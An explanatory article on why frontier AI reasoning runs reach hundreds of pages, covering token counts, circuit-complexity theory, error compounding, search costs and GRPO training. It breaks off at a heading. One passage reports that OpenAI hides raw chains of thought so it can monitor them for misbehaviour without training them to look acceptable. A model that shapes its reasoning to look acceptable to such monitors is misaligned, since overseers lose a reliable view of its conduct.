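# Very long reasoning runs in frontier AI models: why they reach hundreds of pages and what is known about how they are produced

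## What a very long reasoning run is and how its length is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it gives an answer. The working may be a few lines for an easy question, but it can run to hundreds of pages for a research problem. The best-known example is from May 2026, when OpenAI gave an old geometry problem to an unreleased model.

The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat plane. Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than a carefully spaced square grid. OpenAI (2026) gives the grid's count as $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$, where the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. The model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.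 Scientific American reported in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model reached this result after "hundreds of pages" of logic and calculation.

That is a loose measure. Language models don't write in pages, and the same page count can describe several quite different processes.

### How a model comes to write working at all

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model can't erase anything in this loop, so it can only correct a false step by writing more after it. This is one reason why its reasoning gets long.

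The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. The model can use this text as scratch paper because it reads everything it has already written, up to a limit called the context window.

You can get a chain of thought from an ordinary language model by asking for one. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, traces the "think step by step" trick to a May 2022 paper, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. The model has already trained on many worked solutions, and the prompt makes it more likely to write similar text without changing the model itself.

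Reasoning models differ in how they are trained. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that produces a long internal chain of thought before it responds, and credited this ability to reinforcement learning. In outline, the model writes, say, sixteen complete attempts, called rollouts, at a problem with a known answer, showing its working in each. A program checks which final answers are right. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more probable and the text of the failed ones less so, and the process repeats over a very large number of problems. Nobody has to write example solutions or grade individual steps.

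Willison quotes OpenAI's list of what o1 learned to do this way: correct its own mistakes, split a tricky step into simpler ones, and change approach when the current one fails. All of these use tokens. OpenAI also found that o1's performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute (computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model), which gives developers a reason to let the chain grow.

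### From tokens to pages

The usual conversion takes 0.75 words to a token and 500 words to a page:

- 500 words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 670 tokens per page
- 300 pages × 670 tokens ≈ 200,000 tokens

"Hundreds of pages" could mean anything from 200 to 900 pages, which at this rate is about 130,000 to 600,000 tokens. The rate also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and developers change their tokenizers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page for one of the company's models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 150,000 words, which is the familiar 0.75 words per token. But for the tokenizer that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, the same reference page equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words, compared with 750,000 for older models. At the newer rate, a page of text takes about 900 tokens and 300 pages take 270,000. The same text now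 counts as about 35% more tokens, so two models' token counts can differ by that much even when their reasoning contains the same number of words.

Mathematical text departs further from the rate of 670 tokens to a page. Tokenizers have single tokens for common English words, but each symbol, bracket, subscript and typesetting command in a formula may need its own token. The exponent in Erdős's grid count, for example, takes about a dozen tokens to write but contains almost nothing a word counter would recognise. Such notation raises the number of tokens on a page, while the layout of displayed equations lowers it, since one equation can take up two or three lines with almost no words on them. The net effect depends on how much of a trace is prose and how much is algebra. For a mathematical run, the rate is therefore good enough to tell thirty pages from three hundred, but not for finer distinctions.

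### Four different things that people call a long run

From here on, a run means everything a system generates on one problem. If a run is 200,000 tokens long, or 300 pages, the system could have used those tokens in at least four ways.

The system can write one unbroken chain of reasoning. It generates each token with all the earlier ones in context, so an argument on page 290 can use a lemma from page 4. The context window and the developer's cap on a single response limit the chain's length.

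The system can instead use parallel sampling, making twenty independent attempts of 10,000 tokens each and then picking the best or combining several. The total is still 300 pages, but no single line of argument is longer than fifteen pages, and nothing found in one attempt can help the others until all twenty have finished.

Compaction is a way of continuing a chain past the context window. If the window holds 50,000 tokens, the model might write 48,000 before the system replaces them with a summary of 2,000 and the model carries on. This can be repeated more or less indefinitely, but by page 290 the model can see only what the summary kept of page 4. Ordinary conversations already handle reasoning more crudely. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, illustrates an exchange of several turns in which the visible messages carry over from turn to turn while the system discards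 the reasoning behind them.

Finally, a run can be the joint output of several agents, copies of a model that divide up the work and exchange messages. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* advertises a model that works this way, planning in stages, handing parts of a task to sub-agents and checking the results, sometimes over several days. A page count for such a run adds together separate chains of reasoning, the messages between them and perhaps the output of tools, so readers can infer very little from it about the length of any one argument.

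The unit distance run was probably a single chain of reasoning rather than the work of a team of agents. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose one that was not "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by the nine mathematicians who checked the result (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), states in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot". These descriptions don't quite settle the question, because a system can sample in parallel or compact its working and still appear from outside to give one reply to one query. The hundreds of pages also don't account for all the compute OpenAI used. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and after checking the proof it measured how often its models succeed on this one with different amounts of test-time compute.

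### Tokens, clock time and human time

Clock time is a poor guide to how much a model wrote, though news reports often give a run's length in hours. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a write-up from DeepLearning.AI, puts the output speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens a second. At that speed, a chain of 200,000 tokens, or about 300 pages, takes about 63 minutes. The model's fast mode is roughly two and a half times quicker and would take about 25 minutes. OpenAI also offers Fast and Ultrafast modes for its GPT-6 Astra. If the 200,000 tokens were split across twenty parallel attempts of 10,000 each, they would be finished in a little over three minutes at the standard speed. An agent that waits overnight for a program to finish, by contrast, runs for many hours and writes almost nothing.

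A third quantity, the "time horizon" published by the AI evaluation group METR, can be mistaken for a measure of run length. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. The horizon was doubling about every seven months when IEEE Spectrum interviewed Megan Kinniment of METR. By November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a 27-hour task in a fraction of that time, and the horizon doesn't measure how many tokens the model writes.

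A model can have a time horizon even when its chain of thought has length zero. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Redwood Research tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), using prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop them from writing any reasoning before the answer. The researchers could still estimate time horizons, partly from how long people take to answer the same questions.

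### How run lengths have grown

In 2022, a prompted chain of thought was typically a few sentences of working on a problem such as school arithmetic. The most continuous record of length since then is the cap developers publish on a single response, which covers both the reasoning and the final answer. Willison noted the caps for o1 and its predecessor when o1 launched in September 2024. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists current and older Claude models side by side, eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding* covers late 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the company's 2026 figures. The page counts below use the 0.75 rate.

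| Model | Date | Most tokens in one response | Pages | Source |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | --- |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | as of September 2024 | 16,384 | 25 | Willison |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 32,768 | 49 | Willison |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 65,536 | 98 | Willison |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 32,000 | 48 | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64,000 | 96 | Anthropic |
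| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 128,000 | 192 | eWeek |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 128,000 | 192 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 128,000 | 192 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's cap quadrupled in the fifteen months between o1-preview and GPT-5.2 and did not change after that. Context windows kept growing, from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4 to 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that uses tools can stop, call a program, read the result and continue reasoning in another response, so the context window becomes the real limit. In Anthropic's 2025 guide to extended thinking, the limit on thinking between tool calls was the entire 200,000-token window. Anthropic also allows responses of up to 300,000 tokens on some models for requests submitted in batches, which is 450 pages at the old rate and about 330 on the newer tokenizer.

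If the unit distance run was 300 pages, or 200,000 tokens, it would not fit into a standard response from any model in the table. The context window of GPT-6 Astra could hold five runs of that length.

A run can end before it reaches its cap. Anthropic warned in the same guide that Claude may not use its whole thinking budget, especially when the budget is above 32,000 tokens. OpenAI says in *Reasoning models* that a request ordinarily uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. It advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Willison recorded a suggested budget of around 25,000 in September 2024. The guide now covers GPT-5.5, several generations later, so OpenAI's recommended allowance for everyday work has hardly changed while the caps have quadrupled.

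Measurements of how much models actually write are scarcer, and one of them shows a decrease. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post about figures from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025 and got about 27% of them right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 got the same score on the same set with 5 million tokens, nearly 90% fewer. But o4-mini was on its high effort setting and GPT-5.2 on low (effort is a control with which the user tells the model how much to reason). The comparison therefore shows that reaching an old score takes much less writing than it used to, but not how much the newer model writes at its highest setting on problems that are hard for it, which are the runs that fill hundreds of pages. GPT-5.5's top setting was "xhigh", which OpenAI recommends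 for tasks that need "very long rollouts", and GPT-6 Astra adds a higher one called "max".

On this evidence, models need less text than before for routine problems, but the longest permitted runs have become much longer, and people now give models problems hard enough to use the extra length.

### What kind of record a reader has in front of them

People use the phrase "the model's chain of thought" for at least four kinds of text, so anyone studying a long run needs to know which kind they are reading.

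The raw trace is the chain exactly as the model produced it. For the leading commercial models, almost nobody outside the developer sees one. OpenAI explained why it hides the chain when it launched o1, in a passage that Willison reproduces. The company wanted to monitor the chain for misbehaviour, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain to look acceptable. It did not want to show users the unpolished result. It also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the text. He disliked the policy because it left him paying for text he could not inspect. Anthropic returned the full thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then switched to summaries with Claude 4.

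Users of a product get a short summary instead of the raw chain. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the raw chain. On the newest Claude models, the summary is off by default. Anthropic also sends the customer the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer's software can return it unread when the conversation continues. OpenAI supplies a summary on request. Both companies bill for the whole hidden chain, and OpenAI reports its length in tokens with each response, so a customer can know exactly how long a trace is without being able to read it. An example in OpenAI's guide shows 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning.

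An abridged trace is a shortened or rewritten version of a run's raw trace, released by the developer. OpenAI published one alongside the unit distance proof and called it an "abridged version" of the chain of thought, but Smithsonian Magazine quotes a different description, a "rewritten summary". If OpenAI rewrote the text rather than only cutting it, the sentences may not be the model's own, including the lines that Alon and colleagues quote in their paper as the model's thinking. Scientific American reports that no outside expert has seen the original output, only an edited version, so OpenAI is the only source for the figure of hundreds of pages.

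A reconstructed account is further removed from the original reasoning. A model reads the raw trace and the finished proof, then writes a narrative of how the result came about. This can be much easier to follow than the trace, but the model writing it already knows the result and may reduce two hundred pages of failed attempts to a sentence or make a lucky step look planned. The finished proof is no substitute for a trace either. The file that the mathematicians checked in May 2026 differed slightly from the model's original output because people had improved its exposition with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

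## Theory: why hard problems can need long written working

Alon and colleagues fit their simplified version of the unit distance proof into about five pages, yet the model that found the original wrote hundreds. Some of the difference may be wordiness, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect long working on hard problems. A language model can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write something down. A long argument has more places to go wrong, so it needs more checking. And anyone who doesn't know which approach will work has to try several.

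### Written tokens as extra steps of computation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token in the context, mixes in information from earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. The model handles all positions in a layer at the same time, so a longer question adds parallel work but no sequential steps. A model with 100 layers goes through 100 layers of work before it produces the first token of the answer, however hard the question is.

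Writing gets around this limit because each token the model produces is fed back in as input, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as increasing the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the chain. For a model with 100 layers, a chain of 200,000 tokens allows up to 20 million layers of sequential work.

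To make this precise, theorists compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the known results for transformers that answer immediately. Essentially all of them show that such models can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, assuming a fixed number of layers and, typically, internal numbers with about log n bits of precision.

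Feng and colleagues applied this limit to two fairly elementary tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both using whole numbers modulo a prime. Their result depends on a second class, $\mathsf{NC}^1$, where gates have at most two inputs but the circuit's depth may grow like log n. If $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, no fixed number of layers is enough to answer either kind of problem directly at every size, even if the layers' width grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With written working, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any length, and four for the equations.

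In the written solution for arithmetic, each line carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. If an expression has m operations and no brackets, and each number or sign is one token, the lines add up to m² tokens. A hundred operations therefore take 10,000 tokens, or about 15 pages, and only a hundred of those tokens are newly computed numbers.

### How much each written token is worth

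Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens first. Let $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ be the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer working one step at a time, can solve in about t(n) steps. And let $\mathsf{SPACE}(s(n))$ be the set that it can solve with about s(n) cells of memory. Then

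$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n).$$

A transformer that writes $t$ tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in $t$ steps, but it can't do anything that needs much more than $t$ cells of memory. A Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly $t^2+n^2$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the input. This limits how much computation the transformer can do per token.

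| Tokens written before the answer | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | ---: | --- |
| None | 0 | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About log n | 10 | Only problems that need about log n memory |
| About n | 1,000 | At least everything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| Any polynomial in n | n² = 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time |

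The proof of the left-hand inclusion shows why the chain has to carry real content. Each token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer uses these records to work out what is in the current memory cell. It adds up all the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote.

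Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a version for circuits. A transformer of fixed depth that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. They write this as $\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$, where log n means that the list of numbers the model keeps for each token grows in proportion to log n, and 1 means that precision stays constant. For each gate, the model looks back for the gate's inputs, computes its output and writes it as one token. Li and colleagues use this to explain an older experiment in which a model printed a row of dots before answering and did no better than when it answered at once. The dots took up as many tokens as real working but held no intermediate results.

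The same paper also argues that very short chains add little because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain at once. Suppose the model writes ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so the circuit can give each one its own branch, evaluate all the branches in parallel and keep the one that is consistent. With 1,000 tokens there are $2^{1000}$ possible chains, which is far too many for each to have its own branch.

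### An example: composing a list of permutations

A permutation of five objects is a rearrangement of them, which we can write as the numbers 1 to 5 in some order. To compose two permutations, use the entries of the second as positions to read from in the first. Take this list of three:

(2,3,1,4,5), (1,2,4,3,5), (5,2,3,4,1)

Reading positions 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 of the first permutation gives (2,3,4,1,5). Reading positions 5, 2, 3, 4 and 1 of that gives (5,3,4,1,2), which is the answer. The order matters, because swapping the first two permutations gives (2,4,1,3,5) at the first stage instead. So counting how often each permutation appears in the list isn't enough to find the answer.

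A model that writes down the running result needs only that result and the next permutation at each step. There are 120 permutations of five objects, so each step amounts to a lookup in a 120 × 120 table, and the same table works for a list of any length. A list of 1,000 permutations takes about 1,000 written results, or 5,000 tokens at five tokens each.

Li and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth with log n precision can do this for lists of every length without writing, again assuming $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. (Strictly, their theorem covers the yes-or-no question of whether the list puts everything back where it started.) They also trained small transformers on the task. Even shallow models did well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5.

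The researchers tested whether the written steps helped only by giving the model more information during training. They trained other models to predict the same running results at earlier positions, without writing them out and reading them back. These models didn't solve the task.

But a list of permutations can also be composed in neighbouring pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 permutations to one in ten rounds. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer model could in principle handle about a million permutations without writing anything. The theorem still holds, because for any fixed number of layers some lists are too long, but those lists could be longer than any context window. At realistic lengths, the small models fail largely because they have few layers and because of the solutions training finds. The case for serial steps is stronger for problems with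 no known shortcut of this kind, such as working out the output of an arbitrary circuit, which is another task in these experiments.

### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The impossibility results depend on $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, which almost everyone in the field believes but nobody has proved. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is open even whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Theorists can prove very little about what circuits can't do. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the established lower bounds for general circuits on comparable problems are only linear in the input length. An OpenAI preprint from November 2026 may contain the first stronger bound, an argument that checking a list for duplicates takes at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive $a$, but independent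 specialists have yet to confirm it. Widely used assumptions about hardness can also turn out to be false. Hundreds of studies rely on one called the exponential time hypothesis, and The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. That hypothesis is separate from $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, but the episode is a reason to keep stating the impossibility results as conditional.

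One separation needs no such assumption. If a transformer's precision stays constant as the input grows, it needs written steps to determine whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and n steps are enough. This follows from Li and colleagues' theorems and an old result about circuits without majority gates. However, this is a rather weak model of a transformer, since with constant precision it can't even spread its attention evenly over a long input.

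The positive results prove only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this doesn't imply a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. Their construction also uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered network, although Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that simulates Turing machines with the softmax attention used in practice. The experiments don't settle the question of learning. Li and colleagues designed the chains by hand and trained the models to reproduce them. Feng and colleagues also supplied step-by-step demonstrations. Their models then coped with inputs longer than those in training, whereas models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) is part of newer theoretical work on learning itself.

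The theorems also cannot predict the length of a mathematical run. They describe how the required working grows with the input, but Erdős's conjecture is one fixed statement a few lines long. The constructions also use one compact symbol per step, while a model writing English may use fifty tokens where five would do, or do part of the work inside its layers without writing it down.

The theoretical results bear on which kind of long run is useful. Parallel sampling produces more text without adding sequential steps. Compaction allows more steps but reduces the memory available for intermediate results. When a problem needs many dependent steps and many intermediate results, one unbroken chain is hard to replace with either method.

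### Errors and the cost of checking

More steps also mean more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each step of an argument is right with probability p, and the argument works only if all n steps are right. Two steps are both right with probability p × p, three with probability p × p × p, and so on:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n.$$

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the odds are even:

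$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of making no errors falls to half after about 693 steps for p = 0.999 and about 69 steps for p = 0.99. If a step is a line of working about 50 tokens long, a chain of 200,000 tokens has 4,000 steps, and a model with p = 0.999 completes them all without an error 1.8% of the time.

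Suppose the model also checks its work and fixes 95% of its errors. The error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 per step, and the number of steps it has an even chance of completing correctly rises from 693 to about 13,900. The chance of getting 4,000 steps right rises from 1.8% to 82%. If checking a step takes as much text as writing it, checking doubles the length of the chain but allows an argument twenty times as long with the same chance of success. Checking is therefore a reason for long chains even when the model already knows how to solve the problem.

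Whether checking is worth the extra length depends on how accurate it is. Suppose the model also raises a false alarm on 2% of its correct steps, and in one false alarm out of a hundred it replaces a correct step with a wrong one. This adds 0.0002 to the error rate per step, four times the rate that remained after checking. The length at which the model has even odds of finishing without an uncorrected error drops to about 2,800 steps. False alarms also make the working longer. In 4,000 steps, the model would make about four real errors and stop to reconsider about eighty correct steps.

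A second check is likely to catch a smaller share of errors than the first, because the same model does both and tends to miss the same kinds of errors. If the second check caught 95% of what the first one missed, the odds of an uncaught error would reach 50% at about 277,000 steps. But if the model can't detect 4% of its errors however often it looks, rechecking can't extend that length past about 17,300 steps.

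### Are errors really independent?

Obviously not. But the formula needs less than full independence. The chance of an error-free chain is always exactly

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that step k is right given that every earlier step was right. We get $p^n$ whenever these conditional chances are all equal. So if one mistake makes further mistakes more likely, the formula can still be correct, because a chain with one mistake has already failed. What changes is the chance of recovering. A checker that works from a page of wrong results may find that everything is consistent.

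Averaging over whole chains, including the parts after an error, underestimates $p_k$. Li and colleagues avoided this by giving their models the correct chain so far and asking for the next token, partly to save computation. They counted a chain as right only if every token was right. They noted that this slightly understates how often a model answers correctly, since a faulty chain can still lead to the right answer.

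The $p_k$ need not be equal, however. If the error rate starts at 0.001 and rises steadily to 0.002 by step 1,000, the chance of having made no errors falls to one half after about 545 steps, instead of 693 at a constant rate. Experiments on long execution can test whether reliability decays like this.

Variation between problems has the opposite effect, raising the overall success rate above what the formula gives for the average error rate. Suppose half the problems have an error rate of 0.0001 per step and half have 0.0019, so the average is still 0.001. Over 4,000 steps, the model completes 67% of the easier problems without error and almost none of the harder ones. Its overall success rate is about 34%, compared with 1.8% from the formula. A respectable score on long tasks can therefore come almost entirely from the easier half, and the average error rate would overstate the model's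 chance of solving one of the harder problems.

Another reason not to apply $p^n$ to a whole run of several hundred pages is that only the steps in the final argument must all be right, and that argument may be a small part of the text. An algebra slip in an abandoned approach usually does no harm, though it does if the approach would otherwise have worked.

### Search and missing hints

Most of the text in a hard run could be abandoned approaches. In his contribution to the paper by Alon and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes a way to think about how many there might be. He and members of his Cambridge research group have been trying to work out what makes a proof difficult. They call their informal idea "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after the Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. By analogy,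 the difficulty of a proof is the length, in bits, of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it.

As it stands, this doesn't quite work. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying every sequence of k bits, and there are $2^k$ of those. Gowers therefore suggests something like

$$2^k + t,$$

where t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof once they have the hints. The two terms trade off against each other. A longer hint leaves less to work out, so t falls, but the hint is harder to find by guessing.

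For the unit distance problem, Gowers imagines the hints as parts of a question on an exercise sheet. The first is to look for a counterexample. In a book of standard hints, this might take a single bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. He argues that it should count for more here, because most people thought the conjecture was true and it had never occurred to him to try disproving it. Under the usual measure of surprise, for example, an idea that you give a probability of 1/16 is worth $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits.

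The next hint is to generalise the best known construction. Erdős's grid is a set of Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many similar number systems to try instead. Will Sawin, another of the nine mathematicians, gave a third hint, which was to use a sequence of number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain prime ideals (the analogues of prime numbers in these systems) bounded in size. Even with this hint, the rest of the proof probably wouldn't be a routine exercise. Gowers's impression is that the full set of hints would still be fairly short, since much of what the proof needs was already in the literature, but he acknowledges that this is speculative.

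A few missing hints can make a run very long. Suppose, for illustration, that a model lacks six bits of hint, equivalent to six yes-or-no decisions, and needs 3,000 tokens to try an approach and give up on it. Trying all 64 combinations would take 192,000 tokens, or nearly 290 pages. On average, the model would find the right one about halfway through, after some thirty failures and 140 pages. A seventh missing bit would double these totals. Hundreds of pages of working could therefore come from a handful of decisions that the model had no good way of making in advance, rather than from deep reasoning throughout.

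The doubling assumes that a failed attempt gives no clue about which of its choices was wrong. If the model could tell after each decision whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most two tries per bit. Six bits would take at most 12 tries instead of 64, and twenty bits at most 40 instead of about a million. Real mathematics falls between these two extremes. An approach can look promising for the wrong reasons, or look hopeless until the last step is found, and much of what people call mathematical taste is the ability to tell early which approaches will work.

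Taste can also lead people to give up too soon. Thomas Bloom, another contributor to the paper, says that for a person to find this counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (a branch of algebraic number theory) to finish the job. He thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with routes that a person would have dismissed, and credits its patience together with its broad technical knowledge. Gowers similarly says that a model has time to try quite hard to prove something that is probably false. An attempt that might take a person a month might add ten pages to a model's working.

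A search can be split into separate attempts instead of run as one long chain. Sixty-four attempts running in parallel could each test one combination, and they would finish sooner. A single chain does better when later attempts can use what earlier ones revealed, for example when the way the third attempt fails suggests what to try fourth. A run full of unrelated false starts would therefore be a poor use of a single chain.

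If every missing bit doubles the search, a run a thousand times longer makes up for only about ten more bits. At 3,000 tokens an attempt, a problem with forty missing bits would take more than $10^{15}$ tokens, which no developer will pay for. But k depends on the expert as well as the proof. A hint that one mathematician needs is the first thing another would try. Each bit of guidance a model learns in training halves the search it has to do in writing, so better training could shorten the working on a given problem while bringing harder ones within reach.

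## Training experiments on open models: how reinforcement learning lengthens reasoning

The theorems don't show whether training produces models that use long reasoning well. The best evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Researchers can rerun the training, change one part of it at a time and see how the length of the answers changes.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

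This line of research began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train a base model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage, hypothesizing that human examples might limit what the model could discover.

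At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each. It had a short instruction to give its reasoning first and then its answer, each inside its own tags. An attempt earned one reward if a program found the final answer correct, and another of equal weight if the tags were in the right places. Researchers call rewards that a program can compute this way verifiable rewards. Neither reward depended on how the model reasoned or how much it wrote.

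Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Accuracy rose most on harder problems. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, it went from about 55% to 90%, while on the three easiest levels it quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. Over the same period, the answers grew steadily longer, until the model was using hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem.

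The extra text included more checking. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that tend to mark reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers contain more of every word, which may explain part of the increase. The word "wait" appeared rarely early in training, occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and much more often after step 8,000. The researchers concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 they raised the limit on a single attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, or from 49 pages to 98, and both length and accuracy jumped. That change could explain some of the surge in "wait".

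These chains were still far shorter than hundreds of pages. DeepSeek later built a set of training examples from correct solutions by an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor to R1-Zero. The mathematical examples averaged 6,094 tokens, or about nine pages.

### How GRPO turns right and wrong answers into an update

DeepSeek trained the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second model to predict from a partial answer how good the whole answer will be. Guo and colleagues point out that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict its early steps. GRPO does not use a second model, and instead compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question.

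Suppose the model makes G attempts and attempt i earns reward $R_i$. GRPO gives it an advantage of

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes an attempt's tokens more or less likely, and its size determines how strongly.

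A correct attempt gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts at the question are right. If only one attempt in sixteen is right, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. If all the attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is usually written

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{L_i}\right], \qquad S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{KL}\Big).$$

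$L_i$ is the number of tokens in attempt i, and $S_i$ is the sum of one term per token. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ compares the t-th token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the attempt. The "clip" function removes the incentive to push this ratio further once it has moved by more than ε. The last term, weighted by β, discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

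Clipping affects unlikely tokens most. With the common setting ε = 0.2, training can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012 before the model writes new attempts, while the limit has no effect on a token that already has a probability of 0.9. This can stop a model from learning unusual moves, perhaps including the words that begin a change of approach. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raised ε to 0.28 for probability increases for this reason. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, which lets a probability grow elevenfold.

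### Why the answers get longer

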